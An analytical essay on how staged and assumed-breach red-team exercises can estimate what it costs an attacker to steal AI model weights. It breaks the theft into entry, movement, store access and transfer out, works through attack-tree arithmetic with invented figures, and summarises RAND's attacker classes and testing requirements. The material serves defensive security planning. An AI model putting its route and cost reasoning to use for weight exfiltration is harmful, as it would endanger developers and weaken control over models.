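# Assumed-breach and staged red-team exercises as a way to cost each phase of model weight theft

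## Red-team exercises that begin partway through an attack

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack it as a real adversary would. According to the glossary entry *red team* from NIST, the US standards agency, the aim is to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and which defences work. For a company that develops AI, an obvious target for the exercise is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explained why a thief would want them. Training a leading model from scratch at the time took data, algorithmic work and computing power, with reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it.

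A company might hire a red team to find out what it would cost an attacker to steal model weights from its checkpoint store, the storage system that holds saved copies of a model during and after training. But a red team works for a fixed fee over a fixed period. Under the European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a scheme for testing banks and other financial firms, active testing lasts at least 12 weeks, and the team has to get through three or more attack scenarios in that time. If the team spends those 12 weeks failing to obtain a first login, the firm learns that its outer defences held against that team for 12 weeks, but nothing about the defences further in.

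*Dispelling Myths of Red/Blue Cyber Competition Through Metrics* (Phan, 2020) gives figures for this problem. Phan, who works at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, took them from CyberForce, a competition in which college students defend small networks against volunteer red teams. The organisers had planted 22 weaknesses in the networks, of which about four on average still worked when the attackers tried them. The attackers found no way into the networks of 20% of the student teams, even after adding more people. Those teams scored well, but because no one broke in, the exercise did not show whether they could read logs, notice an intruder or respond to one. One of them asked the red team afterwards to run its whole playbook with the defences lowered.

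Five virtual machines attacked for about eight hours are very different from a corporate network, as Phan points out, so the 20% figure does not generalise to companies. But in a network of any size, the later defences go untested until somebody gets in. Phan recommended that the organisers give the red teams access from the start, so that the rest of the exercise would not depend on their breaking in.

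### Assumed breach

A red-team exercise that begins partway through an attack is called an assumed-breach exercise. The team starts inside the organisation, on the premise that some attacker will get in. The organisation provides whatever the team needs to start, such as a login or a laptop. Anything it provides this way, which the team would otherwise have to win, is called granted access. European tests of financial firms call such help a leg-up and have their own rules for it. In a staged exercise, the organisers start, time or cost each phase of the attack separately, so the team can attempt a later phase even after failing at an earlier one.

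Firms that sell red-team exercises give mostly economic reasons for starting inside. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) warns that phishing or an attack from the internet can use up a significant part of an engagement and leave the client knowing little about what happens afterwards. TrustedSec's *Assumed Breach* says red teams first responded to better defences by adding time, until engagements ran to several months and some clients could not afford them. The shorter format costs less. The security firm Sophos, for example, offers a two-week exercise that starts from a compromised machine or set of credentials, as well as a fuller one that starts outside.

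These are sellers' accounts, but the reasoning is sound for a client who wants to test detection and response, though less complete for one who wants to estimate the cost of an attack. SpecterOps treats a breach as a matter of time, and cites Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency, as saying that anyone determined to get in will do so. Even if that is right, getting in may take an afternoon or two years. An assumed-breach exercise doesn't measure the cost of entry, so someone has to estimate it from other evidence.

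A penetration test looks for weaknesses and exploits them, often in a single system. According to SpecterOps, the testers make no effort to hide, which lets them work faster. A red team does hide, and the defenders do not know that a test is under way. An hour count from a penetration test therefore leaves out the work of staying unnoticed, which may be most of the work for a patient attacker.

A few people in the organisation must still know about the exercise. This control team, called the white team in older texts, manages the risks and approves any access given to the testers. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), firms should keep the team as small as possible, because warning the defenders would spoil the test of how they detect and respond to an unexpected attack.

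### The four phases of weight theft

Costing a theft in parts requires parts with clear edges. Each phase needs a state in which it starts and a state in which it ends, so that two people with the same logs would stop the clock at the same moment. Weight theft divides into four:

- Entry starts with the attacker outside, holding no more access than any member of the public. It ends with a foothold, which is control of one account or machine inside the network.
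- Movement starts from the foothold and ends when the attacker controls an account or machine that has permission to reach the checkpoint store. Most of the work here is lateral movement, going from one compromised machine or account to others, usually while collecting greater privileges.
- Store access starts with that permission and ends when the attacker can read a complete and usable copy of the weights, including any keys needed to decrypt them.
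- Transfer out starts with the readable copy and ends when all of it is on a machine outside the network that the attacker controls.

The ECB's framework has a coarser division, in which red teams plan their time for "in, through and out" phases. The last phase covers both the action on the target and the exit. For weights, these are worth separating because they face different defences, and an attacker could beat one and be stopped by the other. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require free read access to the full weights, so a developer can put the store behind interfaces that resist copying, which raises the cost of store access. The weights of a frontier model also run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or block as it leaves.

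The cost of preparation is harder to assign to one phase. Attackers study the company and build tools before entry, so entry is the natural phase to assign it to, but a tool or a staff list may be useful in all four phases.

### Where an exercise can start

The starting point determines which phases the exercise can be used to estimate the cost of, and whose attack it resembles. *Assumed Breach 101* (Lang, 2023) lists the attackers an assumed-breach start can represent: a malicious insider, or an outsider who has tricked an employee, broken through the perimeter or stolen a device. For weight theft, suppliers also belong on the list, since they often hold accounts on their customers' systems or provide the machines.

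| Starting point | Phases skipped | Attacker it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Low-privilege account with no role in model development | Entry | Outsider after phishing an ordinary employee |
| A real employee's credentials | Entry, except for the login itself | Outsider who phished or bought a password; employee who lends a login |
| Research workstation | Entry and the early part of movement | Outsider who took over or stole a researcher's machine; recruited researcher |
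| Privileged account, such as an administrator's | Entry and most or all of movement | Recruited administrator; supplier who maintains the systems |
| The weight server itself | Entry, movement and most of store access | Recruited engineer who runs it; supplier of its hardware or software |

The later in the attack an exercise starts, the less of the theft's total cost it can estimate. A team that starts on the weight server can measure how long it takes to transfer the weights out, but very little else. That may be all the company wants to know, as long as nobody later quotes the result as the cost of stealing the model.

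The same starting point can also represent attackers with very different costs. An attacker can gain access to a research workstation by phishing a researcher or by recruiting one, but a recruited researcher also brings knowledge of where the checkpoints are, who uses them and what behaviour would look odd. A red team given only the workstation is testing the outsider's attack. If the client wants to test the insider's attack, the control team also has to brief the red team on what the insider would know.

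The starting point also affects whether people believe the result. OODA Loop's *Every Cyber Attacker is an Insider* recounts how the chief information officer of a listed company told its board to disregard a successful red-team exercise because the team had "insider access". That access was a network connection without user credentials, which the team had obtained both by phishing an employee and by plugging into a network socket in a building open to the public. Recording what it would have cost an outsider to gain the same access might have prevented the objection.

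### What "cost" can mean

An attacker's cost, or work factor, is the effort needed to succeed, and no single unit measures all of it. Calendar time runs from the start state of a phase to its end state. Skilled hours are the labour within that time, and the two can differ widely. For example, an intruder may wait three weeks for an administrator to log in and do hardly any work in that time. Money, equipment and the access that the attacker must already have before the phase can begin are each counted separately. The last component is the risk of being caught, and a red team can at least record how the defenders respond. Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* recommends measuring the time until the defenders detect the red team, until they contain it, and until they have evicted it.

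Sandia's *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008) sorts the measures a red team might collect into six classes. One class, attack-based metrics, fits the costing of a theft because it covers the "capabilities and commitment required to undertake a given attack successfully". Sandia's *Collect Data to Address Target Metrics* (2008) splits capability into the costs of discovery, development and execution. In a weight theft, discovery would include learning which system holds the checkpoints and who may read it. Development would be building whatever tool the attack needs, and execution would be the access and labour spent in carrying it out. Commitment has three factors: time, the degree of stealth the attack requires, and intensity, meaning what the attackers are willing to risk, such as going to prison.

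Granted access is hard to place in this scheme because a team that receives a login skips both the execution of entry and all the discovery and development that a real attacker would have needed to get that login.

Sandia advises treating money as a "resource multiplier" and not necessarily as a resource, since it is useful only once an attacker turns it into people, skills or tools, and the spending may bring no gain or even a loss. This is a reason not to quote every phase in dollars. For example, if store access requires a cooperative employee on one particular team of eight, a larger budget may not produce one.

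Sandia's *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008) combines the measures by breaking an attack into discrete actions, giving each action a value on each metric, and comparing the resulting demands with what a given adversary has. A proposed defence changes these values, for example by raising the skill an action needs from level 3 to level 5. The paper also ranks adversaries in a table of eight threat levels, from organisations with hundreds of technical staff and decades available down to individuals with a few days or weeks. Attackers at the seventh level have more people and more time than those at the sixth, but rank lower because they know less about computers. This ranking suggests that Sandia did not think labour and time simply make up for skill, yet anyone who converts a phase into hours has to assume that they do.

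Sandia suggests getting the values by asking several experts or by carrying out attacks and measuring them, and observes that experts are sometimes cheaper. But when Bodeau and Graubart (2013) reviewed earlier experiments for MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, in *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary*, they found that one measure, Red Team Work Factor, had been too vague to support good comparisons. They also found the results of separate experiments hard to compare or aggregate, chiefly because each experiment rested on different assumptions about its environment. A staged exercise could have the same problem, since each phase is in effect an experiment with its own environment. It is safest to report the units side by side for every phase, along with its starting point.

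### The red team's bill and the attacker's cost

The invoice is the easiest figure to obtain from an exercise, but it doesn't measure what the attack would cost a thief. Sandia's *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) lists what drives the price of a penetration test, including the scope, scale and complexity of the target, the number of teams, and the safety or criticality of the assets. Complexity matters to a thief too, but a thief has no duty to keep the client's systems running. The price also reflects the market for testers, because a shortage of testers raises their fees without making the client's checkpoints harder to steal. *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), from Malta's financial regulator, the MFSA, cites a Bank of Italy paper that found a shortage of skilled professionals and a concentrated market in this kind of testing.

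The cost of a test also includes the client's own labour, which an attacker doesn't need. Based on the weekly hours in the ECB's guidance, the head of a control team spends between 412 and 954 hours on one test from preparation to closure, and each other member spends between 248 and 528.

Other differences make the real attack more costly than the exercise, or make the exercise a poor imitation of it. ECB observes that real attackers may have months to prepare and work free of the legal and ethical limits that bind a red team. A red team that is given information skips the months an attacker would spend gathering it. Its members also do not risk prison, so their records never show the intensity that Sandia counts as part of an attack's cost. Red teams may also be less skilled than real attackers. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, reported for fiscal year 2018 that a gap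 remained between the military's own red teams and the most capable adversaries, and blamed lack of preparation time among other things. *Red Team Methodology*, an older page on Sandia's approach, notes more generally that a given red team can imitate some adversaries and not others. A good team might need ten hours for work that takes a mediocre team forty, or that the mediocre team never finishes.

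So the invoice can be higher or lower than the attacker's cost, and no fixed discount converts one into the other. The hours, skills, tools and detections logged for each phase are a better basis for an estimate. Suppose a company has these records from four separate exercises, one for each phase: 40 skilled hours for entry, 200 for movement, 120 for store access and 80 for transfer out. The total, 440 hours, would measure the work needed for the whole theft only if each later exercise started from the exact foothold won in the one before, with defenders no more alert than they would have been at that point in a continuous attack. The exercises would also have to follow the route a thief would take, and Sandia's working assumption is that adversaries take the easiest route, other things being equal.

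## When the costs of separate phases can be added

Adding 40, 200, 120 and 80 hours to get 440 follows one of the two rules for costing an attack in Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999). An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the ways to reach it branching out below, down to single steps. If the attacker needs every step in a group, their costs are added. If any one step would do, the attacker takes the cheapest, and only its cost counts.

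Schneier gives the example of a safe, with made-up prices. A thief can cut it open, pick the lock or learn the combination. The cheapest method that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay until the bribe would cost $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire people to make threats for that amount. Likewise, making one route to weight theft harder raises the cost of the theft only until another route becomes the cheapest.

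Money is only one of the units that a red team might record, and other units combine differently. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, listed the rules for several of them:

| Quantity | Steps that are all needed | Alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Add | Take the lowest |
| Time, with steps done in turn | Add | Take the lowest |
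| Time, with steps done in parallel | Take the longest | Take the lowest |
| Skill | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| Probability of success | Multiply | Take the highest |

The phases of a weight theft mostly happen one after another, so their calendar times can be added, except where work overlaps, as when one person prepares the transfer while another is still moving through the network. Skill levels can't be added, because the thief needs the highest level that any phase requires. If an ordinary intruder can manage three of the phases but store access takes a specialist in the company's storage software, the thief has to find that specialist. The estimate should therefore give total hours, total money and the highest skill level as separate figures.

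### Conditions for a plain sum

The 440-hour total already depended on a single route and on each exercise starting where the last one ended. In full, four conditions have to hold before the sum of separate phase costs equals the cost of a theft:

- All the figures belong to one route. Entry by phishing and store access by a recruited engineer are both real costs, but the engineer would have made the phishing unnecessary.
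- The team finished every phase. Hours spent on a phase that ran out of time are not the cost of completing it.
- No cost appears in two phases.
- Each phase starts in the state in which the last one ended, and that includes what the attacker has learned.

The phases must all lie on a single route, which is why it matters that Sandia tells red teams not only to time how long it takes to pick the front-door lock, but also to record that the back door has no lock. A staged exercise can easily break this condition, because the organisers choose where each phase starts and may choose a point that no thief on the same route would reach.

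The fourth condition is the hardest to check. Some attack trees can require steps to succeed in a fixed order, so they can show that movement comes after entry. But the analyst assigns each step a single cost, so the cost of movement is the same whether entry went undetected or triggered alarms.

### A worked example

Suppose an attacker faces the following costs and chances of success. All the figures in this example and its later variations are invented. Each try at a phase costs the full amount whether or not it works. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) treats steps that can fail the same way. The tries are independent, so a failure does not change the odds of the next one.

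| Phase | Cost per try | Chance of success per try | Expected cost if only the failed phase is retried | Expected cost if every failure means starting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | $200,000 | 0.5 | $400,000 | $1,250,000 |
| Movement | $80,000 | 0.8 | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| Store access | $150,000 | 0.5 | $300,000 | $375,000 |
| Transfer out | $70,000 | 0.8 | $87,500 | $87,500 |
| Total | $500,000 | 0.16 for all four | $887,500 | $1,962,500 |

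The plain sum is $500,000, which is what the theft costs if every phase succeeds on the first try. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 16%. This is also the chance that an attacker with exactly $500,000 gets the weights, because one extra try at even the cheapest phase would exceed the budget.

If the attacker keeps its position after a failure, it can retry the phase that failed. A phase that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so its expected cost is c/p, where c is the cost of one try. The expected total is then

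c₁/p₁ + c₂/p₂ + c₃/p₃ + c₄/p₄ = $887,500.

Now suppose instead that every failure leads the defenders to throw the attacker out, so that the next attempt has to begin with entry. Each attempt pays for entry, but pays for a later phase only if the earlier ones worked. The expected cost of one attempt is

c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + p₁p₂p₃c₄ = $200,000 + $40,000 + $60,000 + $14,000 = $314,000.

Each attempt has a 16% chance of success, so the expected total is $314,000 / 0.16, or about $1.96 million. The last column of the table reaches the same total by dividing each phase's cost by the chance of getting from the start of that phase to the end of the theft, then adding the results. Entry accounts for 40% of the plain sum but 64% of the total with restarts, because the attacker pays for it again after every failure in a later phase. An assumed-breach exercise, which starts after entry, would in this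 case leave out nearly two thirds of the expected cost.

Real attackers would probably fall somewhere in between. If failures in entry and movement go unnoticed and the attacker can retry, but a failure in store access or transfer out gets it evicted, the expected total is $1.71 million. The same four prices and four probabilities can therefore give a total of $0.89 million, $1.71 million or $1.96 million, depending on how much progress the attacker loses when a phase fails. A red team can record whether it still had its foothold after each failed try.

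It also matters whether a figure is an expected cost or a maximum. An attacker who makes one attempt and then gives up pays at most $500,000, but $314,000 on average. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) gives a smaller example. Each of two components has a 50% chance of a fault, and an attacker can disable a faulty one at a cost of 10. An attacker who looks for faults before acting has a 75% chance of success and spends at most 10, but 7.5 on average. Attacking both components without looking costs 20.

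Drug development is a real example of how costs add up when a failure means starting over. A company whose drug fails in a late trial usually goes back to another candidate rather than repeating the trial until it works. According to *Comparison of Research Spending on New Drug Approvals*, each approved product takes an average of about 8.5 trials in phase 1, 5.1 in phase 2 and 1.8 in phase 3. For the US National Institutes of Health, one trial in each phase costs a total of $16.8 million, and the failed trials add $75.4 million per approval.

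Drug researchers can do this calculation because they have records of many trials. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, for instance, drew on databases with thousands of negotiated trial contracts. Even so, *Repurposing biosimilars, rethinking costs* cites two very different estimates of the cost of failures, 1.99 and 5.71 times the out-of-pocket cost of development. A staged exercise usually runs each phase once, which gives a cost and a single success or failure. One result is not enough to tell a success probability of 0.5 from one of 0.8.

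When an attacker can choose between routes, the cheapest one sets the cost of the theft. Suppose the attacker can pay $150,000 to recruit an employee whose access replaces entry and movement. The plain sum falls to $150,000 + $150,000 + $70,000 = $370,000. Because this insider route is now the cheapest, the company could double the cost of entry without raising the cost of the theft. Recruitment can fail, but if the attacker can retry failed phases and pays $150,000 for each approach to an employee, the insider route has the lower expected cost as long as more than 30% of approaches succeed.

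Both routes include store access and transfer out. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (2024), which deals with steps whose costs are uncertain, points out that the totals of routes with a common step are not independent. This helps a company compare the two routes. The plain sum for the insider route is $130,000 lower whatever store access costs, so the company can find out which route is cheaper before it knows what either one costs.

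### When a failure changes the next try

A failed try at a company is often evidence that the next try will fail too, but the retry formula treats the tries as independent. Suppose that half of all companies are easy to enter, with a 90% chance of success per try, and half are hard, with a 10% chance, and that the attacker cannot tell which kind it faces. The first try still succeeds half the time, but a company that survives it is probably a hard one, so the second try succeeds only 18% of the time. Entry now takes 5.6 tries on average instead of two, and costs $1.11 million instead of $400,000. A red team that ran one try at each of many companies would find the same 50% success rate whether the companies differed in this way or each had a 50% chance of being entered.

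An attacker in this position would not keep spending on entry indefinitely. The survey *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) describes models with "fully-adaptive" attackers, who choose each step based on earlier successes and failures. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) includes a proof construction in which the attacker can try a defence once and go elsewhere if that fails, because a second try is less likely to succeed.

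The rule that the cheapest route sets the price can fail when an attacker can switch routes. Suppose the only available insider now costs $600,000 and recruitment is certain to work. An attacker who sticks to the outside route spends $1.21 million on average to reach the end of movement, and one who goes straight to the insider spends $600,000. An attacker who tries entry once and turns to the insider only if it fails spends $550,000 on average, which is less than either.

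Attackers may also not know what the routes are. In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche used software to track an attacker's estimated mean effort on a large working computer system for more than a year. They gave each step a success rate λ, so its mean effort is 1/λ. With a single route, the total mean effort is the sum of these values, as in the retry formula. With several routes, they rejected the assumption that the attacker takes the shortest, because mapping all the routes would require privileges the attacker had not yet gained. A recruited administrator, or a red team briefed on the network, may already know the routes.

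They compared two other kinds of attacker, one who never turns back after choosing a route and one who keeps every untried option open. Take two routes, each with two steps of mean effort 1. The shortest-path total is 2, but their formulas give 1.5 for the attacker who never turns back and 1.25 for the one who keeps every option open. These attackers do better without a map than one who follows the shortest path because the model lets all open attacks progress on the same unit of effort. That may be reasonable for calendar time if the attacker has enough people, but two attacks in parallel need two sets of skilled hours, so the lower figures can't be read as monetary costs.

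### Costs counted twice

Suppose a $60,000 tool is useful in both movement and transfer out. If the logs for both phases include its full price, the plain sum of $500,000 is $60,000 too high. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give a minimal example in which an attacker must complete two branches, and one step, costing 2, satisfies both. Adding the branches' separate costs gives 4 instead of 2.

Schneier saw reuse as a strength of attack trees. An analyst can take the cost of, say, opening a safe from an existing tree and use it in a larger one without knowing the details. This works if the smaller tree shares no steps with the rest of the larger one. If it does share steps, the details matter, and finding the cheapest attack is computationally hard in general, though with four phases and a handful of tools anyone can do it by hand. An analyst can therefore give each shared item its own line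 in the accounts. Shared items are easier to spot when the attack is drawn as a graph, in which several routes can pass through the same step. Sandia lists this among the merits of attack graphs, along with removing redundancy found in trees.

Phases can also share learning, which is easier to overlook than a shared tool. Suppose each of the four teams spent 20 hours learning how the company names its machines and who administers what. The 440-hour total would then include 80 hours of learning, but a thief who kept that knowledge from one phase to the next might have needed only 20.

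Double counting does not change the skill figure, because that figure depends only on the most demanding step in the attack.

### Noise and clean access

The last two errors made the sum too high, but testing phases separately can also make it too low, because it can hide how an early phase affects a later one. An attacker who gets in by sending a phishing message to 300 employees may cause defenders to watch every login for a month. If the store access team starts with unsuspecting defenders, it will measure a higher success rate than the thief would have. In the worked example, halving the chance of success in store access from 0.5 to 0.25 adds $300,000 to the expected total, even if the attacker can retry each failed phase. The US government red-team attacks described later include cases where one phase affected a later one.

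Starting an exercise with granted access also tends to make the sum too low. A login issued by the control team keeps working, while a stolen one may stop working when its owner changes the password or reports a strange message. Suppose that during each try at movement, the attacker has a 25% chance of losing a stolen foothold and having to go back to entry. The expected cost of entry and movement together rises from $500,000 to $700,000. An exercise that starts from dependable access would miss the extra $200,000, even if another team had measured the cost of entry perfectly.

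Granted access can sometimes also make a phase look slower than it would be for a real thief, because a newly created account has no old emails, saved files or forgotten permissions that could save time. The control team can reduce both errors by copying the state of a real employee's account, including how long such access would probably last. If it can't, the log should at least record the differences, so that readers can tell whether the figure is likely to be too high or too low.

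### Phases that nobody finished

If a red team spends $150,000 on store access and runs out of time before getting it, the cost of that phase is censored, meaning that it is known only to be more than $150,000. Adding it to the costs of three finished phases gives a total of more than $500,000, and the total must always be quoted with the "more than". People can easily omit it after a staged exercise, because the control team grants the access so that the next phase can begin, and the hours spent on store access are then logged in the same way as those for a finished phase.

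Repeating the phase with several teams does not remove the problem. If three teams finish store access in 80, 120 and 160 hours and a fourth gives up after 300, the average for the teams that finished is 120 hours, but this leaves out the hardest case. Counting the fourth team as if it had finished at 300 hours raises the average to 165, which is still too low because that team would have needed longer.

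Health economists face the same difficulty when a study ends before its patients die. *Long-term costs of colorectal cancer treatment in Spain* divides the illness into three phases of care with defined end points, much as a staged exercise does. According to the paper, pooling unfinished patient histories with complete ones understates total cost because it omits the costs patients incur after the study ends.

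Correcting for this requires assumptions. Under the model that Ortalo and colleagues used, in which every hour of effort is equally likely to bring success, the estimate is the total hours spent divided by the number of successes, which here is 660 / 3, or 220 hours. If no team has succeeded, the method gives no finite estimate. The model also implies that an attacker who spends enough effort will eventually get through, but a particular team might never get into a well-built checkpoint store.

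Most methods for unfinished records also assume that the stopping point is unrelated to the outcome. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains why costs usually break this assumption. A healthier patient runs up costs slowly, so the bill is lower when observation stops and would also have been lower at death. Similarly, if a red team of two and a red team of ten both stop after 12 weeks, the larger team has spent much more by then, and probably would have by the time both finished. The tutorial cites advice that the bias is small when few records are incomplete, but one unfinished phase out of four is a large share of the evidence on a theft.

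A lower bound can be enough to show which of two routes is cheaper. If entry from outside remains unfinished after $200,000, the outside route costs at least $500,000. The insider route, with every phase finished, costs $370,000. The company then knows that the insider route is cheaper, even though it doesn't know the full cost of entry from outside.

### Typical costs do not add up to a typical total

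Attack costs are likely to be skewed. No attempt can cost less than zero, and most may be fairly cheap, but occasionally one takes months. When costs are skewed this way, a few very expensive attempts pull the mean above the median (the value that half of all attempts fall below).

Suppose four independent phases each have a median cost of $100,000 and a lognormal distribution with sigma 1, meaning that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve whose spread is sigma. About two thirds of the time, a phase then costs between $37,000 and $272,000. The mean cost of one phase is $100,000 × e^(1/2), or about $165,000, so the mean total is about $660,000. The median total is roughly $550,000. Both are higher than the $400,000 sum of the medians, because the chance that at least one of four phases costs far more than its median is much greater than the chance that any particular one does.

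*Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, from GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, has an example of the same mistake in a different field. It estimates the cost of 32 unmanned aircraft from seven components, each with a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion, but when GAO simulated the full ranges, the chance that the programme would cost that much or less was only about 15%. A budget of $2.61 billion had a 50% chance of being enough, and $2.79 billion had an 80% chance.

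Most of the gap comes from the software. Its most likely cost was $35.5 million per aircraft, with a range of $32.3 million to $52.5 million. Under a triangular distribution, which GAO says analysts typically use, its mean is about $40 million. A weight theft could have a similar component. If three phases are routine and store access might take either two weeks or a year, store access will determine most of the total and nearly all of the uncertainty. The ranges may also be too narrow, since GAO notes that expert opinion has been shown to cover only 60% to 85% of possible outcomes.

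Mean costs can be added even when the phases depend on each other, provided that each mean describes the phase as the thief would meet it. Medians generally can't be added, but they could be if the four lognormal costs always rose and fell together, because one good security team defended all four phases. The median total would then be $400,000. The mean would still be $660,000, and very expensive thefts would be more common than with independent phases. Anyone adding up phase costs should use means, and should simulate the total to estimate how large a budget would probably be enough.

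A single run of each phase gives only one draw from an unknown distribution, not a mean or median. If the distribution is skewed to the right, that draw is more likely to fall below the mean than above it. For one of the lognormal phases above, the chance is 69%.

### What the attacker already owns

Even if all of these errors were corrected, the total would still depend on who is attacking. In RAND's example, an analyst might estimate that it costs $500,000 to buy or develop a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser. But states with large cyber programmes continually build and maintain such capabilities, and can reuse them. Their marginal cost, the cost of one more attack given what they already own, is therefore much lower than the end-to-end cost, which includes development. RAND gives this as one reason why current assessments may underestimate the threat.

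Splitting each price in the worked example into reusable assets, such as tools and infrastructure, and work specific to this theft shows how much the argument changes. If the reusable part is $140,000 for entry, $40,000 for movement, and $30,000 each for store access and transfer out, it totals $240,000, and the remaining $260,000 is specific to this theft. The attacker keeps the reusable assets after a failure but must pay for the specific work again at every attempt.

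| What happens after a failure | Every try paid in full | Newcomer who buys reusable assets once | Attacker who already owns them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing fails | $500,000 | $500,000 | $260,000 |
| Attacker retries the failed phase | $887,500 | $700,000 | $460,000 |
| Attacker starts again from outside | $1,962,500 | $1,090,000 | $850,000 |

The last column supports RAND. An established attacker pays roughly half of the full price if nothing fails or if it retries failed phases, and well under half if it has to start again. But the newcomer's total also falls, by $872,500 in the restart case, because it can reuse a tool bought for the first attempt in later ones. The earlier assumption that every attempt costs the full amount therefore overstated the cost even for an attacker starting with nothing. The marginal cost is still far from zero, and in this example most of it is for entry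 and store access, which an attacker has to repeat at each company.

RAND's argument is weaker if tools lose value when they are discovered. Defenders who find one may report it to the software maker, who fixes the weakness, and the tool is then worth less in every other operation the state had planned. In the restart case there are 5.25 failed attempts on average. If each exposed $140,000 worth of entry tools, the attacker would lose $735,000 in tools on top of the $850,000 it spent on the theft. A state might then save its best tools for another target, or use cheaper ones. An attacker that goes unnoticed avoids this loss, so a company has a reason to care about detection even when it comes too late to stop the theft.

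A defence that only makes a common kind of tool more expensive to develop deters newcomers but has little effect on a state that already has one. Forcing attackers to study a storage system that exists nowhere else raises the cost for all of them, because that work is specific to the theft.

RAND's argument is a good objection to quoting one price for stealing a model, but analysts could still estimate a price for a particular attacker. Schneier said that analysts should combine attack trees with knowledge about the attackers, who differ in skill, access, money and aversion to risk. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a book excerpt on attack trees, notes that the costs in its example assume an attacker who hires other people for each task. It suggests that time might be a more useful measure for a skilled attacker who works alone. It recommends modelling as many types of attacker as are realistic,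 since the trees are quick to draw.

From the figures above, a company could estimate that a state service with its own reusable tools, no insider at the company and the ability to keep its foothold after a failure would expect to spend another $460,000, while a criminal group starting with nothing would expect to spend $700,000. Either estimate could be wrong, but a reader can see what it depends on and what evidence would change it. The models of weight theft discussed later, which combine expert estimates phase by phase, require the same assumptions, whether stated or not.

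The company will rarely know what a foreign intelligence service already has, but it can ask its red team to log costs in a way that lets others calculate the total for different attackers. Sandia's division into discovery, development and execution is a good start because most development produces something reusable, unlike most execution. Discovery should be split further, because knowledge of a widely used product can be reused against other targets, while knowledge of one company's checkpoint store is useful only against that company.

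## What security guidance for AI developers says to test

A developer planning a staged exercise can take much of the test list from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. RAND compiled them from interviews with 32 experts, academic papers, government and company security reports, and press accounts of real attacks. Fourteen of the experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, including eight in information security. The others included government security specialists and two people who study insider threats. RAND kept a vector on the list if someone had used it successfully in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to uses that had never become public.

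The experts then rated how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker. RAND showed them draft ratings, asked for corrections, and held in-person workshops to discuss them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on ratings they thought were wrong. The published ratings are therefore a rough centre of expert opinion and are not based on red-team tests.

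### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, numbers them OC1 to OC5, and defines each by the maximum resources a single operation in that class can use.

| Class | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What the attackers already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
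| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

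Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five classes. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop an OC3 operation. The wording for SL5 is weaker: one could plausibly claim that the system stops most OC5 operations.

The budgets are small for the number of people. An OC4 operation has $100,000 per person for the year, which must cover all other expenses as well as staff. That is plausible only if the attacker already owns most of its tools and infrastructure, as RAND's definitions assume, so the budgets are closer to marginal costs than to full costs.

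The budgets are not estimates of what a theft would cost. The definition of SL3 implies that an outside operation with $1 million would probably fail, but not that $10 million would be enough, because an OC4 operation also has more people and help from a state. The definition also doesn't set a minimum on what an insider would spend. OC3 includes, for instance, a senior member of the research team, who has far less money than a crime syndicate but far more access. RAND put the two in one class because defending against them takes a similar investment, but the two attackers' own costs could be very different.

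### What each level requires developers to test

At SL1, the developer's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year. Outside testers first appear at SL2, and the requirements become much more demanding at SL3 and SL4. Most of RAND's measures correspond to one or two phases of a theft, although RAND does not divide a theft into phases itself.

| Level | Measure | Phase tested |
|---|---|---|
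| SL2 | Phishing drills on the company's own staff | Entry |
| SL2 | Penetration test by an accredited outside firm | Depends on what the firm may attack |
| SL3 | Penetration tests of buildings | Entry, by a physical route |
| SL3 | Outside red team with employee credentials | Movement and later phases |
| SL3 | Any further access that the red team requests | Whichever phase the access opens |
| SL3 | Continuous penetration testing, especially of the interface to the weights | Mainly store access |
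| SL3 | Separate test of each independent security layer | Whichever phase the layer protects |
| SL4 | Research into attacks on the interfaces to the weights | Store access |
| SL4 | Manual and automated attempts to get data out of the weight server | Transfer out |
| SL5 | Dedicated search for unknown flaws in software | Any |

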